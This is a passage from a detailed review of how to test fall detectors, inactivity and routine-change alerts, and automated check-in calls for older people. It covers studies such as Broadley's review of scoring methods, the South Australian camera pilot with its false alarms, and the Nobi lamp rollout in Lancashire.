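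| Aziz and colleagues | Sensor on waist or chest, 19 residents and patients | 8 of 10 (80%) | 2.2 |
| Palmerini and colleagues | Sensor on lower back, people at raised risk of falling | 116 of 143 (81%) | 13 |
| Kamo and colleagues, after a software update | Ceiling camera, three residents | 23 of 34 (68%) | 0.2 |

The last column converts each test's results to a common unit. The results still aren't fully comparable, because Palmerini and colleagues recorded only in the daytime, when people move most, while the cameras in Tokyo also recorded at night.

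Sensitivity was about 80% in three of the tests, but two of those included very few falls. Catching 12 of 15 falls is compatible with a true sensitivity from 52% to 96%, and catching 8 of 10 with one from 44% to 97%. The rule that Kangas and colleagues tested caught only 30% of the falls in Palmerini and colleagues' recordings, so its good result did not carry over to other people.

Aziz and colleagues trained their classifier entirely on staged falls by ten young adults, yet it worked fairly well on older people. They attribute this partly to the staging, which copied videos of real falls in care homes and included stumbles from which the volunteers recovered. Staged falls may therefore be good enough for building a detector, even if they are a poor way to test one. False-alarm rates varied widely between people. Some had no false alarms, while the worst-affected patient had 0.3 an hour,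 or about seven a day. Several care-home residents found the waist sensor uncomfortable when they sat or used the toilet, and staff took it off them, so the researchers had to rely on the chest sensor in the care home.

The Boston result is the worst in the table for missed falls. Of the pendant's 128 alerts, 111 (87%) matched no fall in the staff's records, even though Lipsitz and colleagues accepted any match within eight hours. Over six months, that was only about one false alarm per resident every 12 weeks, because the device raised very few alerts of any kind. A buyer who asked only about false alarms per day would have rated it highly despite the falls it missed.

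The Boston figures also depend on staff noticing falls, and staff may miss many of them. In the Tokyo test, two researchers watched all the video without knowing which falls the software or the staff had recorded. They found 74 falls by six residents in 6,272 hours, of which staff had reported 21, or 28%. If the Boston staff also recorded only 28% of falls, the residents had about 310, and some or even most of the 111 "false" alerts may have been genuine. The pendant would still have missed most falls, because its 128 alerts could have covered at most 41% of them.

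The Tokyo study also has a useful design. Kamo and colleagues used the first four residents to find faults in the software, such as body points in the wrong place, then settled on a new version and tested it on three others. Sensitivity rose from 40% to 68%, but the share of alerts that were real fell from about 52% to 42%, and false alarms rose from roughly 0.12 to 0.22 per room per day. Because the two groups were different people, it is unclear how much of these changes came from the update. The 34 falls by three people are also a narrow basis for predicting how the camera would do elsewhere, and one of the researchers works for the company that runs the home.

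### Scores that hide failures

Even in a test on real falls, the scoring method can make a detector look better than it is. *Methods for the Real-World Evaluation of Fall Detection Technology* (Broadley, Klenk and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 22 such tests. Half of them had nine participants or fewer, and the median number of falls was 17.5. Scoring varied so much that the reviewers found the results hard, if not impossible, to compare.

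They mainly criticize specificity, the share of non-falls that raise no alert. Unlike a fall, a non-fall is not a definite event, so testers must decide what to count. One tester might cut a recording into one-second slices and another into one-minute slices, and either might discard the slices in which nothing moved. Including more slices that are easy to recognize as non-falls raises the score. In one test that Broadley and colleagues reviewed, specificity was between 83% and 91% when the testers counted only the more fall-like movements, and at least 98% when they counted almost everything.

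A fall detector with high specificity can still give an intolerable number of false alarms. The weakest classifier that Palmerini and colleagues tested had a specificity of 95.5%, but it had about 115 movements an hour to classify, and getting 4.5% of them wrong meant 5.23 false alarms an hour. Other classifiers in the same test had a specificity of 98.6% and still gave more than 1.5 false alarms an hour. *Digital remote monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis* describes a system of wearable sensors and wireless beacons that had a slightly lower specificity, 98%, but gave only 0.65 false alarms a day.

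Overall accuracy, the share of all classifications that are right, is an even worse measure. Broadley and colleagues cite an algorithm in the 2012 test that was 96% accurate but caught only 14% of the falls. Almost everything in a recording is a non-fall, so software that never raised an alert would score close to 100%. Rankings of whole technologies can also mislead. *Fall Detection in Elderly People* (Gorce and Jacquier-Bret, 2025) found that non-wearable sensors, and systems that combine them with wearables, performed best. Unless the tests used similar people and definitions, this ranking may reflect differences between the tests as much as differences between the sensors.

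Broadley and colleagues recommend reporting sensitivity and positive predictive value, neither of which requires a count of non-falls. To compare systems, they would combine the two into a single score, the F-measure:

F = 2 × true alerts ÷ (2 × true alerts + false alarms + missed falls)

The F-measure is a reasonable way for engineers to compare software on the same recordings, but a care service should not choose a detector by it, because it gives a missed fall the same weight as a false alarm. The effect can be seen in the results for five threshold settings of Palmerini and colleagues' best classifier, with the F-measure calculated from their counts.

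| Falls caught | False alarms an hour | F-measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 54% | 0.06 | 0.67 |
| 64% | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| 81% | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 94% | 2.78 | 0.34 |
| 95% | 5.56 | 0.21 |

The highest-scoring setting misses more than a third of the falls, and even the setting that misses nearly half scores higher than the one that misses 19%.

The two groups also disagree about the false alarm rate. Broadley and colleagues distrust it as a way of comparing studies, because a device gives no false alarms when nobody is wearing it, and few studies report how long people wore theirs. Palmerini and colleagues think every study should report the rate, because it tells users how many false alarms to expect. Palmerini's argument is stronger for someone running a service, and recording the hours of wear deals with Broadley's objection.

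### The evidence for products on sale now

Few independent field tests have counted the falls that current watches, pendants and radar units miss. According to *Exploring the Feasibility of Fall Detection Using Bluetooth Low Energy Channel Sounding* (March 2026), developers still validate many methods mainly on falls that young volunteers stage in laboratories. *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia* (Khanna, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found 13 studies of technology to predict, detect or prevent falls in people with dementia, but six had tested it only on healthy adults. One wearable scored 100% on 105 actions by seven healthy people in their twenties.

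Khanna and colleagues also describe a trial of a commercial radar unit in a Turkish nursing home where most of the residents had dementia. Over three months, the 13 residents with the radar had one fall, and the radar detected it. But one detection out of one fall is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 3%.

New designs continue to produce good laboratory results. The radar in *Real-Time Fall Detection in Indoor Environments Using FMCW Radar* raises an alert only when two neural networks agree, and it caught 13 of 14 falls without a false alarm, but its developers acknowledge that it still needs testing with older adults in real homes. The wrist detector in *Efficient Fall Detection from Wrist-Worn IMU Signals via Knowledge Distillation* is further from ready, since its data came from people under 55 and its developers had not yet run it on a smartwatch. Testing on a live device matters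 because *Enhancing Real-World Fall Detection Using Commodity Devices* (Yasmin, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) reports a notable drop in performance when software trained on stored recordings has to work on a live signal. The paper also identifies soft falls as a continuing difficulty.

Makers mostly publish laboratory scores. In Brew, Faux and Blanchard's *Effectiveness of a Smartwatch App in Detecting Induced Falls* (2022), the app caught 77% of falls by 22 healthy adults. One of the three authors worked for My Medic Watch. BioSensics' pendant scored 100% for both sensitivity and specificity in the laboratory, but when the company applied for US government research money, it wrote that its algorithms "have not been adequately characterized under real-world conditions." It proposed to have 200 older people living at home wear a sensor for 12 months.

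Buyers who want a more independent source can turn to consumer reviews. The Senior List's *The 4 Best Fall Detection Devices in 2026, Tested by Caregivers* (2026) reports that the devices it recommends caught 70% to 80% of its test falls. These falls were also staged, and the site is commercial. Because detectors have been much less sensitive in daily life than in the laboratory, a commissioner would be wise to treat any such score as the most the device is likely to achieve.

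### What to demand of a test

Test participants should resemble the people who will use the service, including any wheelchair users. Rice, Peeler and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of a Fall Detection System for Older Adults*, say that current detectors do not accurately detect falls from wheelchairs, although 80% of wheelchair and scooter users who fall need help to recover. A supplier should be able to state the participants' ages, mobility and cognitive condition, and whom the test excluded. The Tokyo study, for example, excluded people with severe dementia.

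Participants should also use the actual product, with its alerts switched on. Only four of the 22 tests that Broadley and colleagues reviewed used a working alarm, and the others ran software on stored recordings. The supplier should fix the software version and the threshold before the test begins, and report misses and false alarms at that one setting. Otherwise it can quote the sensitivity from a loose threshold alongside the false alarm rate from a strict one. If a later update changes how the software detects falls, the old results no longer apply.

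The test needs enough falls, which usually means many people wearing the detector for months. Estimating a sensitivity of about 80% to within ten percentage points either way takes roughly 60 falls. That requires 60 people for a year if they fall once a year on average, or 100 people for three months if they fall as often as the Cambridge participants. Both estimates are optimistic, because falls by the same person tend to resemble one another. For instance, both of the falls that Aziz and colleagues' software missed came from one patient. Sixty falls by 40 people are therefore much better evidence than 60 falls by three people.

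Someone has to record falls independently of the detector to find out which ones it misses. Video is the best record, but few people would accept it throughout their homes. Staff reports can leave out most falls, as they did in Tokyo, and self-reports depend on memory. The Cambridge researchers' method, with weekly reports and a nurse who followed up each fall, is a workable compromise for private homes if a relative or carer reports for people who may forget. Whoever compares the record with the alerts should decide what counts as a fall before seeing what the detector did. Broadley and colleagues point out that if experts confirm falls by looking at the sensor signal, they may exclude unusual falls, which the software is also most likely to miss.

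The report should give the number of missed falls and say how many happened while the person was wearing the device. Only three of the tests in Broadley and colleagues' review gave the hours of wear, and in one of them people wore the device for an average of 8.1 hours a day. Excluding falls that happened when the device wasn't being worn is fair to the software, but it overstates how well the service protects people. A buyer needs the sensitivity both with and without those falls. It also helps to have a separate figure for people who could not get up, since a device could do well overall by detecting hard falls from which people recover, while missing slow slides that leave them on the floor.

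A test report should give the average number of false alarms per person per day of wear, and the range across wearers. If 20 people average one false alarm a day, each person might have one, or one person might have 20 and the rest none.

A commissioner whose supplier has no such test can run a local pilot to measure false alarms, but a small pilot will include too few falls to show reliably how many the device misses. If 50 people wear the device for three months, they will provide about 4,500 days of data on false alarms, but only about 12 falls if each person falls once a year. If the device detects ten of those, its true sensitivity could still be anywhere between 52% and 98%. To learn more about missed falls, several services using the same device and settings would have to pool their records.

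## Testing alerts about inactivity, changed routines and check-in calls

Alerts about inactivity, changed routines or worrying check-in calls are harder to test than fall detectors. Testers can count falls, but a stroke, an infection, a holiday or a flat battery could each trigger one of these other alerts, and there is no agreement on which of these causes the software should catch.

### Fixed inactivity limits

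Songpa, a district of Seoul, lends infrared motion sensors to older people who live alone or have difficulty moving. The Asia Business Daily's *What Makes Songpa-gu's 'Solitary Death Response' Shine?* describes three alert levels: caution after 8 to 12 hours without movement, alarm after 12 to 24, and danger beyond 24. Care staff check the readings in an app more than three times a day. They phone the resident if something looks wrong and visit if nobody answers.

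At about 9 a.m. on a day in March, a sensor in an 86-year-old's home sent a danger signal. Care staff, who had delivered donated goods there the day before, phoned and got no reply. A support worker set off for the home, contacted a relative who was travelling, found the door locked and called the emergency services. The relative arrived at the same time as the ambulance, and the resident died. The newspaper reports that the family was there when the resident died, and the district counts this as a success because the service is meant to stop people dying alone.

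The system's design made it slow as an emergency response. If the danger signal had its usual meaning, the resident had not moved since before 9 a.m. the previous day. The sensor would have reached the caution level by 5 p.m. and the alarm level by 9 p.m., but the newspaper mentions no response to either. Even an instant response at the caution level comes seven hours too late to prevent a long lie. A limit of this length can save someone who is still alive after many hours, like the man in Delaware who spent 19 hours on a garage floor, but it cannot bring quick help after a stroke.

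Shortening the inactivity limit causes false alarms when people sleep or go out. *Understanding Smart Home Sensor Data for Ageing in Place* (van Kasteren, Bradford and colleagues, 2017) examines six months of motion and power-use data from three older Australians. One of them, called Rupert in the paper, was out from about 10 a.m. to 3 p.m. on Sundays for church and a family lunch. A four-hour limit would raise an alert each time unless a door sensor showed that he had left. An eight-hour limit would not, but some people lie still in bed for nearly that long.

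An alert can also miss an emergency because of what its sensor measures. The care-home resident in Cambridge who crawled around her bed for over an hour would have kept resetting a motion timer. Seoul also uses smart plugs, which, according to Aju Daily, alert carers when a household uses too little electricity. Elizabeth, another of the three Australians, left her television on all day for company. If she collapsed while it was on, her electricity use could look normal. The plugs in The Asia Business Daily's *Yeongju City Strengthens 'Smart Care' Using AI and IoT* respond to a lack of change in power use and light, so they should be more likely to detect a collapse while a television is on.

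### How software learns a routine

*Health management and pattern analysis of daily living activities* (Enshaeifar, Zoha and colleagues, 2018) explains how TIHM, a British project that monitored people with dementia at home, detected changes in their routines.

1. Sensors in rooms, on doors and on the bed and a chair record activity. The software totals it in ten-minute blocks and puts every sensor on a scale from 0 to 10.
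2. It groups similar blocks into "states", such as activity mainly in the kitchen.
3. From past days, it estimates how often each state follows each other state. It does this separately for busy and quiet days.
4. It calculates how unpredictable the sequence is, a quantity called the entropy rate.
5. It repeats the calculation for a further set of past days to find how much the result normally varies. A new day outside that range counts as an anomaly.

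The entropy rate is

ξ = −Σ P(a) × P(a→b) × log P(a→b)

where P(a) is the share of blocks spent in state a, and P(a→b) is the probability that state b comes next. Someone who strictly alternates between kitchen and living room scores zero, because the next state is certain. If the next state were always a coin toss between the two, the score would be 1 (using logarithms to base 2). Restless wandering therefore raises the score and a day in bed lowers it. But the formula leaves out the time of day, so someone who went through the usual sequence of rooms six hours late would get much the same score.

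*An Unsupervised Data-Driven Anomaly Detection Approach for Adverse Health Conditions* (Bijlani, Nilforooshan and Kouchaki, 2022) describes a method that does include timing. It uses data from Minder, a later British platform for people with dementia. The software measures movement in each room, with separate counts for the late evening and the early morning. It compares the latest few days with earlier periods of the same length, averages the differences, and raises an alert if the average is unusually high for that week. Bathroom activity between midnight and 6 a.m. contributed about 30% of the anomaly score, more than anything else.

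### What upsets a baseline

Both methods measure how unusual a day is, not how dangerous it is. When the TIHM team phoned about one day of unusual movement, they learned that the household had guests. Infrared sensors also do not identify who is moving, so a healthy partner making breakfast could hide the fact that the other person has not got up. *TIHM* (Palermo, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a public dataset from the project in which 41 of the 56 people lived with a partner.

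Some people have less of a routine for a system to learn. A service might raise an alert whenever someone did not use their usual breakfast appliance within half an hour of the usual time. By van Kasteren and colleagues' figures, Rupert would set off an alert on 8 of 156 mornings, about one in 20. Jacqui, who travelled often and was away for 47 of the 181 days, would set one off on 36 of 98 mornings, more than one in three. A wider tolerance would spare her the false alarms but also delay an alert when she needed help.

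Weather also changes routines. Elizabeth's bathroom sensor fired an average of 37 times on the hottest days and 20 times on the coldest. When the clocks change, activities tied to daylight shift by an hour.

The software should catch illness, but illness does not always reduce movement. On two days when Rupert seemed unwell, there was less movement in his kitchen and bedroom but much more in his lounge, perhaps because his family or a doctor had come. A count of movement across the whole home might have looked normal.

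Comparing people only with their recent activity can hide a gradual decline. Van Kasteren and colleagues suggest comparing each day with the same weekday over the previous four to six weeks so that the baseline follows the seasons, but it will also follow a slow deterioration. Someone who moves 1% less each week is never more than about 4% below their average for the past six weeks, yet after a year they have lost about 40% of their movement. The researchers had to fit a trend to the whole trial and allow for temperature to find that Rupert was becoming more restless at night and less active by day. To detect gradual decline, a service also needs to compare current activity with a fixed earlier period.

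Another approach is to ask people about their routines. Contreras, Smola and colleagues (2025), in *A Personalised Formal Verification Framework for Monitoring Activities of Daily Living*, interviewed older people in Edinburgh and turned the answers into rules for each person, on topics such as meals, medication and pets. When the sensor record breaks a rule, the software lists the events that broke it, so a carer can see the reason for the alert. They recorded each home for only one to three weeks, which is too short to test the rules over a winter or during a long visit from relatives.

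### What staff found when they checked the alerts

The most detailed recent count comes from *A Community-in-the-Loop Approach to Smart Home Monitoring for Aging in Place* (Fritz, Nguyen-Truong and colleagues, 2026). The paper notes that much of the earlier research took place in better-off settings such as TigerPlace, a retirement community in Missouri, where sensors had detected early signs of declining health. This study followed 48 people on low incomes with several chronic illnesses, nearly all living alone. For six months, software compared each person's movements with their own baseline and raised alerts about changes such as restless nights, less use of the kitchen or 48 hours without opening the door.

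It raised 4,719 alerts, roughly one per person every two days. The share that was useful depends on the definition:

- About 7% needed some action.
- About 1.5% (72) led a health worker or nurse to intervene, often by listening or advising rest and fluids.
- About 0.2% led a nurse to recommend seeing a doctor that day or going to urgent care.

Participants answered fewer than one in ten of the alerts themselves, so health workers had to phone them. The service sent alerts only during weekday working hours, so anything the sensors detected on Friday night was not sent until Monday morning. The software also suppressed repeat alerts of the same type for a week. Fritz and colleagues had told participants that this was not an emergency service and that getting no alerts did not mean they were healthy. Even so, one woman with recent symptoms took the lack of an alert as a sign that she was well.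 The study did not count misses.

For TIHM, Enshaeifar and colleagues report a "sensitivity" of 74% for unusual weeks in 12 people. This is the share of labelled weeks whose label they could validate, and a broken sensor, a trip or a visit could count as a valid explanation. The figure therefore does not show how many emergencies the software caught. For agitation, clinicians checked 74 flags by contacting carers, and a refined model then picked out 70% of the real episodes among those flags. The test did not include episodes that had raised no flag, so these could not count as misses.

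Bijlani and colleagues could count missed events because staff had recorded events separately from the alerts. Their 15 participants had 31 urinary infections, which the clinical team had validated with urine samples, and 10 hospital admissions. On average, the best version of the software detected 84.3% of each person's events and raised about 32 alerts per person over 624 days. Of the alerts, 7.2% matched an event. The researchers regard this figure as nearly meaningless because the other alerts may have reflected illnesses, visitors or faults that nobody had recorded.

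The 84.3% should also be read with caution, because an alert counted as correct if it came anywhere from ten days before the recorded date to seven days after it. If 32 alerts were scattered at random over 624 days, at least one would land in an 18-day window about 61% of the time. The software did better than that, but by much less than the 84.3% alone suggests. The researchers also tried many combinations of settings on the same 15 people and reported the best result for each method, so performance on new people would probably be lower.

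Other Minder studies mainly show how much work such alerts create. A later infection model, in *Digital remote monitoring for screening and early detection of urinary tract infections*, produced an average of 0.06 red and 0.69 amber alerts per person per day, so a service with 1,000 people would receive 60 red and 690 amber alerts daily. In *Remote Monitoring of Physiology in People Living With Dementia* (David, Kolanko and colleagues, 2023), daily readings such as temperature and blood pressure from 82 people produced a median of about one alert per person a week. A team on duty from 9 to 5 followed up the alerts. The paper describes four cases in which this helped, including a high temperature that led to treatment for a urinary infection, but does not report what share of all the alerts was useful.

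The Korean figures come from city announcements. Yeongju's pilot, which used electricity and phone data, produced 136 alerts and identified "several" people at risk of isolation. Seoul's smart plugs covered 2,709 households and detected 154 emergencies. The city's motion sensors had detected 135 dangerous situations by September 2020, according to Seoul Solution's *Seoul Expands Untact IoT Care Service that Saved Lives of the Elderly* (2020).

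| Programme | Alerts | Useful or confirmed | Misses counted? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US homes, Fritz and colleagues | 4,719 | 72 interventions | No |
| TIHM agitation flags, Enshaeifar and colleagues | 74 | Total not reported | Only among the flags |
| Minder movement data, Bijlani and colleagues | About 480 | 7.2% matched a recorded event | Yes, for infections and hospital stays |
| Minder vital signs, David and colleagues | About one per person a week | Four case studies | No |
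| Yeongju pilot | 136 | "Several" | No |
| Seoul smart plugs | Not reported | 154 emergencies | No |
| Seoul motion sensors | Not reported | 135 dangerous situations | No |

In an older British pilot study cited by van Kasteren and colleagues, 46 of the 61 alerts over three months were false. Participants accepted a few, but lost faith in the system when the false alarms kept coming.

### Check-in calls that listen to the answers

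Conversational check-in calls can find problems that motion sensors would miss. In 2024 Talking Buddy, a system from the Korean company Naver Cloud, phoned Chung Yun-hee, a 77-year-old who was vomiting and in severe abdominal pain. She managed only a few words before ending the call, but the software alerted a social worker, who arranged help. Surgeons then operated on her for an acute hernia. ICT&health, which reported her case, also warns that such systems can misunderstand people, interrupt them or make promises the systems cannot keep. It does not report how many false alarms Talking Buddy has raised or how many emergencies it has missed.

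Madrid's PALOMA calls people over 75 who live alone, mainly to find loneliness and social needs. Its pilot made over 5,000 calls and completed over 2,000 conversations, and 646 people asked the city to follow up. These requests show demand for help, but not how many people needed help and said they were fine.

A larger American programme used software to phone home health patients between March and October 2026. HelpSquad's *AI Home Care Assistants for Senior Safety*, which summarises a report in the trade publication McKnight's Home Care, says that the software reached 87.3% of 3,692 patients and completed 7,615 conversations. Only about 2% of patients hung up. The calls revealed 528 warning signs, such as falls, new symptoms and side effects of medicines, or about one in every 14 conversations. After one patient mentioned being short of breath, a nurse visited and found severe fluid build-up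 in the patient's lungs.

HelpSquad notes that the coverage omits how many of the 528 were false alarms and how quickly anyone responded. CareBestie, which makes the calling software, funded the study and lists its author as a senior adviser. HelpSquad itself sells a service that provides staff to answer alerts.

The calls also revealed 266 recent hospital or emergency department visits, which the programme could use to estimate misses. For each visit, it could check whether the patient had answered a call in the days before and, if so, whether that call had raised a warning.

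### What an unanswered call should trigger

The American programme made more than 20,000 calls to get its 7,615 conversations, so most calls failed. Staff would spend most of their time on visits if they followed up every failed call in person, but if they never visited, the service would lose the main advantage of check-in calls, which is that the lack of a reply counts as an alert.

Some people never answer check-in calls. Choi, Khor and colleagues, in *Who is left behind?* (2026), studied 2,990 people in rural Jeongeup, South Korea, who had agreed to receive weekly calls from another Naver service, CLOVA CareCall. Over three months and 12 or 13 calls, 11.2% of them (about 335 people) never picked up. People with lower incomes, more physical limitations or someone else at home were more likely never to answer. People who lived alone or had more symptoms of depression tended to answer more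 often.

Visiting all 335 after every call would take about 250 staff hours a week at 45 minutes each. How much a missed call means depends on how often that person normally misses one. Let e be the chance that an emergency prevents someone from answering a particular call, and m the chance that they miss it although they are well. Then

P(emergency, given no answer) = e ÷ (e + (1 − e) × m)

Suppose the chance of an emergency at the time of a check-in call, e, is one in 1,000. An unanswered call then means a 4.8% chance of an emergency for someone who misses 2% of calls when well, but about 0.25% for someone who misses 40%. If a service considers a missed emergency 99 times as bad as a needless visit, it should visit the first person and try something cheaper for the second.

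When a check-in call goes unanswered, the obvious next step is to call again, but the interval between calls matters. Someone who is in the garden at 9:00 is probably still there at 9:10, when Wake County makes its third call. A later call, or a check on whether anyone has used water or opened a door that morning, would reveal more. If those fail too, the service should contact someone nearby and then send a visitor. After several weeks without any answer, the person needs another form of monitoring, and the service should not count them as protected until they have it.

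Whatever the rule for missed calls, someone who collapses the day after a weekly call would wait six days for the next one.

### Why rescue counts do not show sensitivity

Sensitivity is the number of emergencies that raised an alert divided by the total number of emergencies. A count of rescues gives only the numerator. If Seoul's 2,709 households with smart plugs had 160 emergencies, detecting 154 of them would mean a sensitivity of 96%. The same 154 detections out of 1,000 emergencies would mean 15%, and the city's announcement would be consistent with either figure.

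True anomalies are hard to count because there is no agreed event that defines one. Two researchers watching a video can usually agree on whether someone fell, but they may not agree on whether a restless night was an emergency. Each possible definition has a drawback.

- If any unusual day counts, an alert caused by guests is correct.
- If an alert counts when staff act on it, the result depends on how cautious or busy the staff are.
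- If only a diagnosis counts, every other kind of trouble drops out. Even a diagnosis can be uncertain: Bijlani and colleagues note that it is often unclear when a urinary infection began, and that older people may have bacteria in their urine without being ill.

The way staff collect labels adds a bias. In TIHM and in the American homes, staff contacted people because the software had raised an alert, so they learned little about days without one. Fritz and colleagues' participants had at least 3,900 such days. If problems as serious as the 72 that led to interventions occurred on 1% of those days, the software missed about 40 and its sensitivity was about 64%. At 5%, it missed about 195 and its sensitivity was about 27%. Phoning a random sample of participants on days without alerts would have shown which estimate was closer.

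In Yeongju, delivery workers already make visits that could serve this purpose. They bring health drinks to people on low incomes who live alone, whether or not there has been an alert, and last year they discovered 10 crises in 7,800 visits. If these homes also have sensors, the city could check whether each of the 10 crises had triggered an alert.

Another way to test alerts is to check whether they become more frequent before hospital admissions. *Impact of telemonitoring home care patients*, a trial with heart and lung patients, found that alerts about blood oxygen and heart rate were more frequent in the five days before a related admission than over the whole monitoring period. This is better evidence of a useful signal than a count of rescues, although staff took no further action on 82.4% of all alerts.

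Small deployments rarely reach the point of testing alerts. *Home Health System Deployment Experience for Geriatric Care Remote Monitoring* (Lee, Weakley and colleagues, 2026) describes an 84-year-old with dementia who unplugged the sensors despite written requests not to, and later could not remember doing so. In a second home, the researchers had 30 minutes of labelled video of an 88-year-old demonstrating her daily activities on request. The video may help software recognise routine activities such as toothbrushing, but it contains no emergencies.

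Some services can check their alerts quickly. *Can Intelligent Monitoring Help Older Adults Live Safely at Home Longer?* (Congdon, 2026) describes a Canadian company whose software predicts urinary infections from body temperature and bathroom visits. According to its founder, a nurse arrives within an hour of an alert and tests the person's urine. Those tests could show how many alerts were right, though the article gives no figures. To find infections the software missed, the company would also have to test people who had no alert.

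Before a trial begins, the commissioner should require the supplier to list the events its alerts should catch and how soon an alert must come to count as catching one. Someone independent of the supplier should record those events for everyone in the trial, including people whose sensors were unplugged. The analysis should show how many events the same number of randomly timed alerts would have caught.

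## Introducing a system in a care home

A detector that has done well in tests still has to work in a particular care home, where carers kneel, cleaners mop the floor and people hang coats on chairs. In South Australia, one programme sent staff live alerts while its software was detecting fewer than one real event in 50. In north-west England, another programme had each device record falls for weeks without alerting anyone, and the device went live only after the home had met a series of conditions.

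### The South Australian pilot

SA Health, the state's health department, ran its pilot from March 2021 to March 2022 at Northgate House, a specialist mental health service, and in the aged care service at Mount Pleasant District Hospital. As the pilot began, the responsible minister described the technology as "particularly well suited" to identifying falls (Parliament of South Australia, 2021).

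Cameras and microphones covered the common areas and, where residents had agreed, their bedrooms. The software looked for falls, calls for help, screams and a category called "assist". When it detected one, it texted an off-site monitoring centre, whose operators contacted the care staff. Ron Alalouff, writing for the trade publication IFSEC Insider, reports that the operators did not view any footage, although the system saved the 90 seconds before each event and the five minutes after it. The operators had only the text message, so routing alerts through them added a step but could not filter out false alarms.

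Over the year, the system raised more than 12,000 alerts that nobody could verify as true events, or about 33 a day. SA Health and the two sites had expected about ten false alarms a day, according to iTnews' *South Australia's aged care AI trial produced 12,000 false alarms*. The accounting firm PwC, which evaluated the pilot, found that staff caused many of the alerts. When a carer crouched to help a resident, the software often classed the movement as a "sit-fall", as InDaily's *Thousands of false alerts in ‘botched’ aged care CCTV trial* (2022) explains. These alerts were useless even as a precaution, because a carer was already in the room.

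The software also mistook objects, such as a coat over a chair, for people until the supplier corrected this. Residents who moved around a lot or often cried out set off more alerts, as did cluttered rooms. When several people were in a room, one could block the camera's view of another.

The system also missed most real events. Alalouff reports that it detected less than 2% of them between July and December 2021, and 22% between January and March 2022. Changing the threshold could not have fixed both the missed events and the false alarms, because the software could not distinguish real events from ordinary movements and sounds well enough.

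The pilot included a four-month commissioning phase to calibrate the system. The supplier demonstrated movements on site for the software to learn from, added cameras to cover blind spots and made the microphones less sensitive to background noise. But delays in this phase shortened the active trial, and iTnews reports concerns from the outset that the programmed events did not match how residents usually moved. Apparently, the software did not have to reach a set level of accuracy before staff began receiving alerts.

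### How alert fatigue developed

Staff felt overwhelmed within the first few months, even though 33 alerts a day across two sites is only five or six per site in an eight-hour shift. They had to interrupt other work to check each one, and alerts caused by crouching probably came in bunches, when carers were busy getting residents up or putting them to bed. By the final months staff could no longer respond to every alert, and at least one that they left unanswered was a real fall.

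The software also detected the most real events in those final months. The improvement came too late, because staff had already spent most of a year answering alerts that were nearly always false. They responded much as one would expect from the experiments on unreliable alarms.

The false alarms bothered residents less than staff. PwC found that residents were generally unconcerned by them, and some found the extra attention comforting. It concluded that the technology was "not yet sufficiently accurate" for residential aged care and that the pilot had neither improved nor harmed quality and safety. PwC did not assess how the technology might perform in other conditions, and it thought the pilot might have allowed too little time to adapt the technology. It recommended more testing in context before trying a system across a whole site.

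The pilot cost A$839,564, about 7% over budget. The Parliament of South Australia's *Aged-Care CCTV Trial* records that the equipment was switched off but left in both buildings afterwards.

### Staged installation in north-west England

In July 2023, the NHS body that commissions care in Lancashire and South Cumbria introduced low-cost radar sensors, but care homes soon complained of false alarms and extra work with little benefit. It then chose a ceiling lamp from the company Nobi that detects falls with optical sensors and sends alerts to staff's mobile devices. The lamp also lights up when a resident gets out of bed, and it saves a short sequence of images around a fall. Residents can choose to have these images show the full scene or a stick figure, or to have no images.

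*Evaluation of Nobi Pilot, Lancashire and South Cumbria* (Capstick, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme that installed about 800 lamps in some 80 homes.

1. The commissioners chose homes with many emergency calls for falls. To qualify, a home needed about 22 such calls per 100 beds over six months. Each home received lamps for about a fifth of its bedrooms, and its manager chose the residents most at risk.
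2. An installer surveyed every bedroom for Wi-Fi strength and other conditions, and the commissioners' team used the results to grade each room green, amber or red. Amber rooms needed small repairs, and red rooms could not have a lamp without major work. One home, in Kendal, spent £7,000 on its Wi-Fi.
3. The lamps went into learning mode, in which they recorded falls but did not alert staff. The software mapped each room and adjusted to the resident's movements. Staff learned to use the system and practised responding to simulated falls.
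4. A home could go live only when every lamp had stayed connected at least 99% of the time over a sustained period. The commissioners' team had to approve the change.
5. Nobi watched the live system closely for two weeks. After that, a monthly meeting reviewed any home where staff had taken more than ten minutes to respond to an alert, and the installer called each home monthly to ask about problems.

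The connection requirement deals with a common cause of silent failure, though a lamp that is online 99% of the time can still be offline for 14 minutes a day. The requirement does not measure accuracy, so a lamp that stays connected all month could qualify to go live even if it mistakes kneeling cleaners for fallen residents.

Among staff who answered a questionnaire, 22.6% said they had received no training, and in Kendal the figure was about half. Trained staff were more likely to feel confident managing falls with the lamp. A home that trains its staff only once, before the system goes live, will soon have new and temporary staff who missed the training.

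### Faster responses

The main results come from two sources, the lamps themselves and the regional ambulance service.

| Outcome | Before | Result with lamps live | Source | Comparison homes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average response to a fall | 11 minutes | 3 minutes | Lamps | None |
| Falls per resident per month | 1.85 | About 1.28 (32% fewer) | Lamps | None |
| Ambulance call-outs per home per month | 6.58 | 1.48 fewer (23%) | Ambulance service | 371 |
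| Call-outs ending in a trip to hospital, per home per month | 3.56 | 0.84 fewer (24%) | Ambulance service | 371 |

The faster response is the most believable result, because staff who receive an alert should reach a resident sooner than staff who do not know that anyone has fallen. It is less clear how many long lies this prevented, because Capstick and colleagues report the average and spread of response times but not how many falls led to a wait of more than an hour. From their figures, the share of recorded falls with a wait that long can have been at most 18% in learning mode and at most about 2% in live use, and it may have been much lower in both periods.

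The longest response in live use took 362 minutes, compared with 338 in learning mode. Unless the 362-minute figure is a recording error, nobody came for six hours after an alert. The shortest response took 0.02 minutes, or about one second, so somebody must already have been in the room. That could have been a carer who saw the fall, or a carer who set off the lamp by kneeling. If the data include many alerts set off by carers, the average response looks faster than it was for residents who really fell.

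The evaluation does not discuss the risk that learning mode poses to people who fall. Its averages suggest that the lamps recorded roughly 1,400 falls without alerting anyone. The Kendal manager said that, before the lamps went live, one person there had lain on the floor for nearly two hours. A home can reduce this risk by having the system alert staff during learning mode only if a person still appears to be on the floor after, say, ten minutes. This would spoil the comparison of long response times, but learning mode would still show how many alerts staff should expect.

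### Fewer falls, or fewer recorded falls

The 32% reduction in falls is harder to interpret. Capstick and colleagues compared the same residents in learning mode and in live use, adjusting for the date and for differences between residents. The reduction was about the same when they counted days with at least one fall instead of total falls, so double counting on a single day probably does not explain it.

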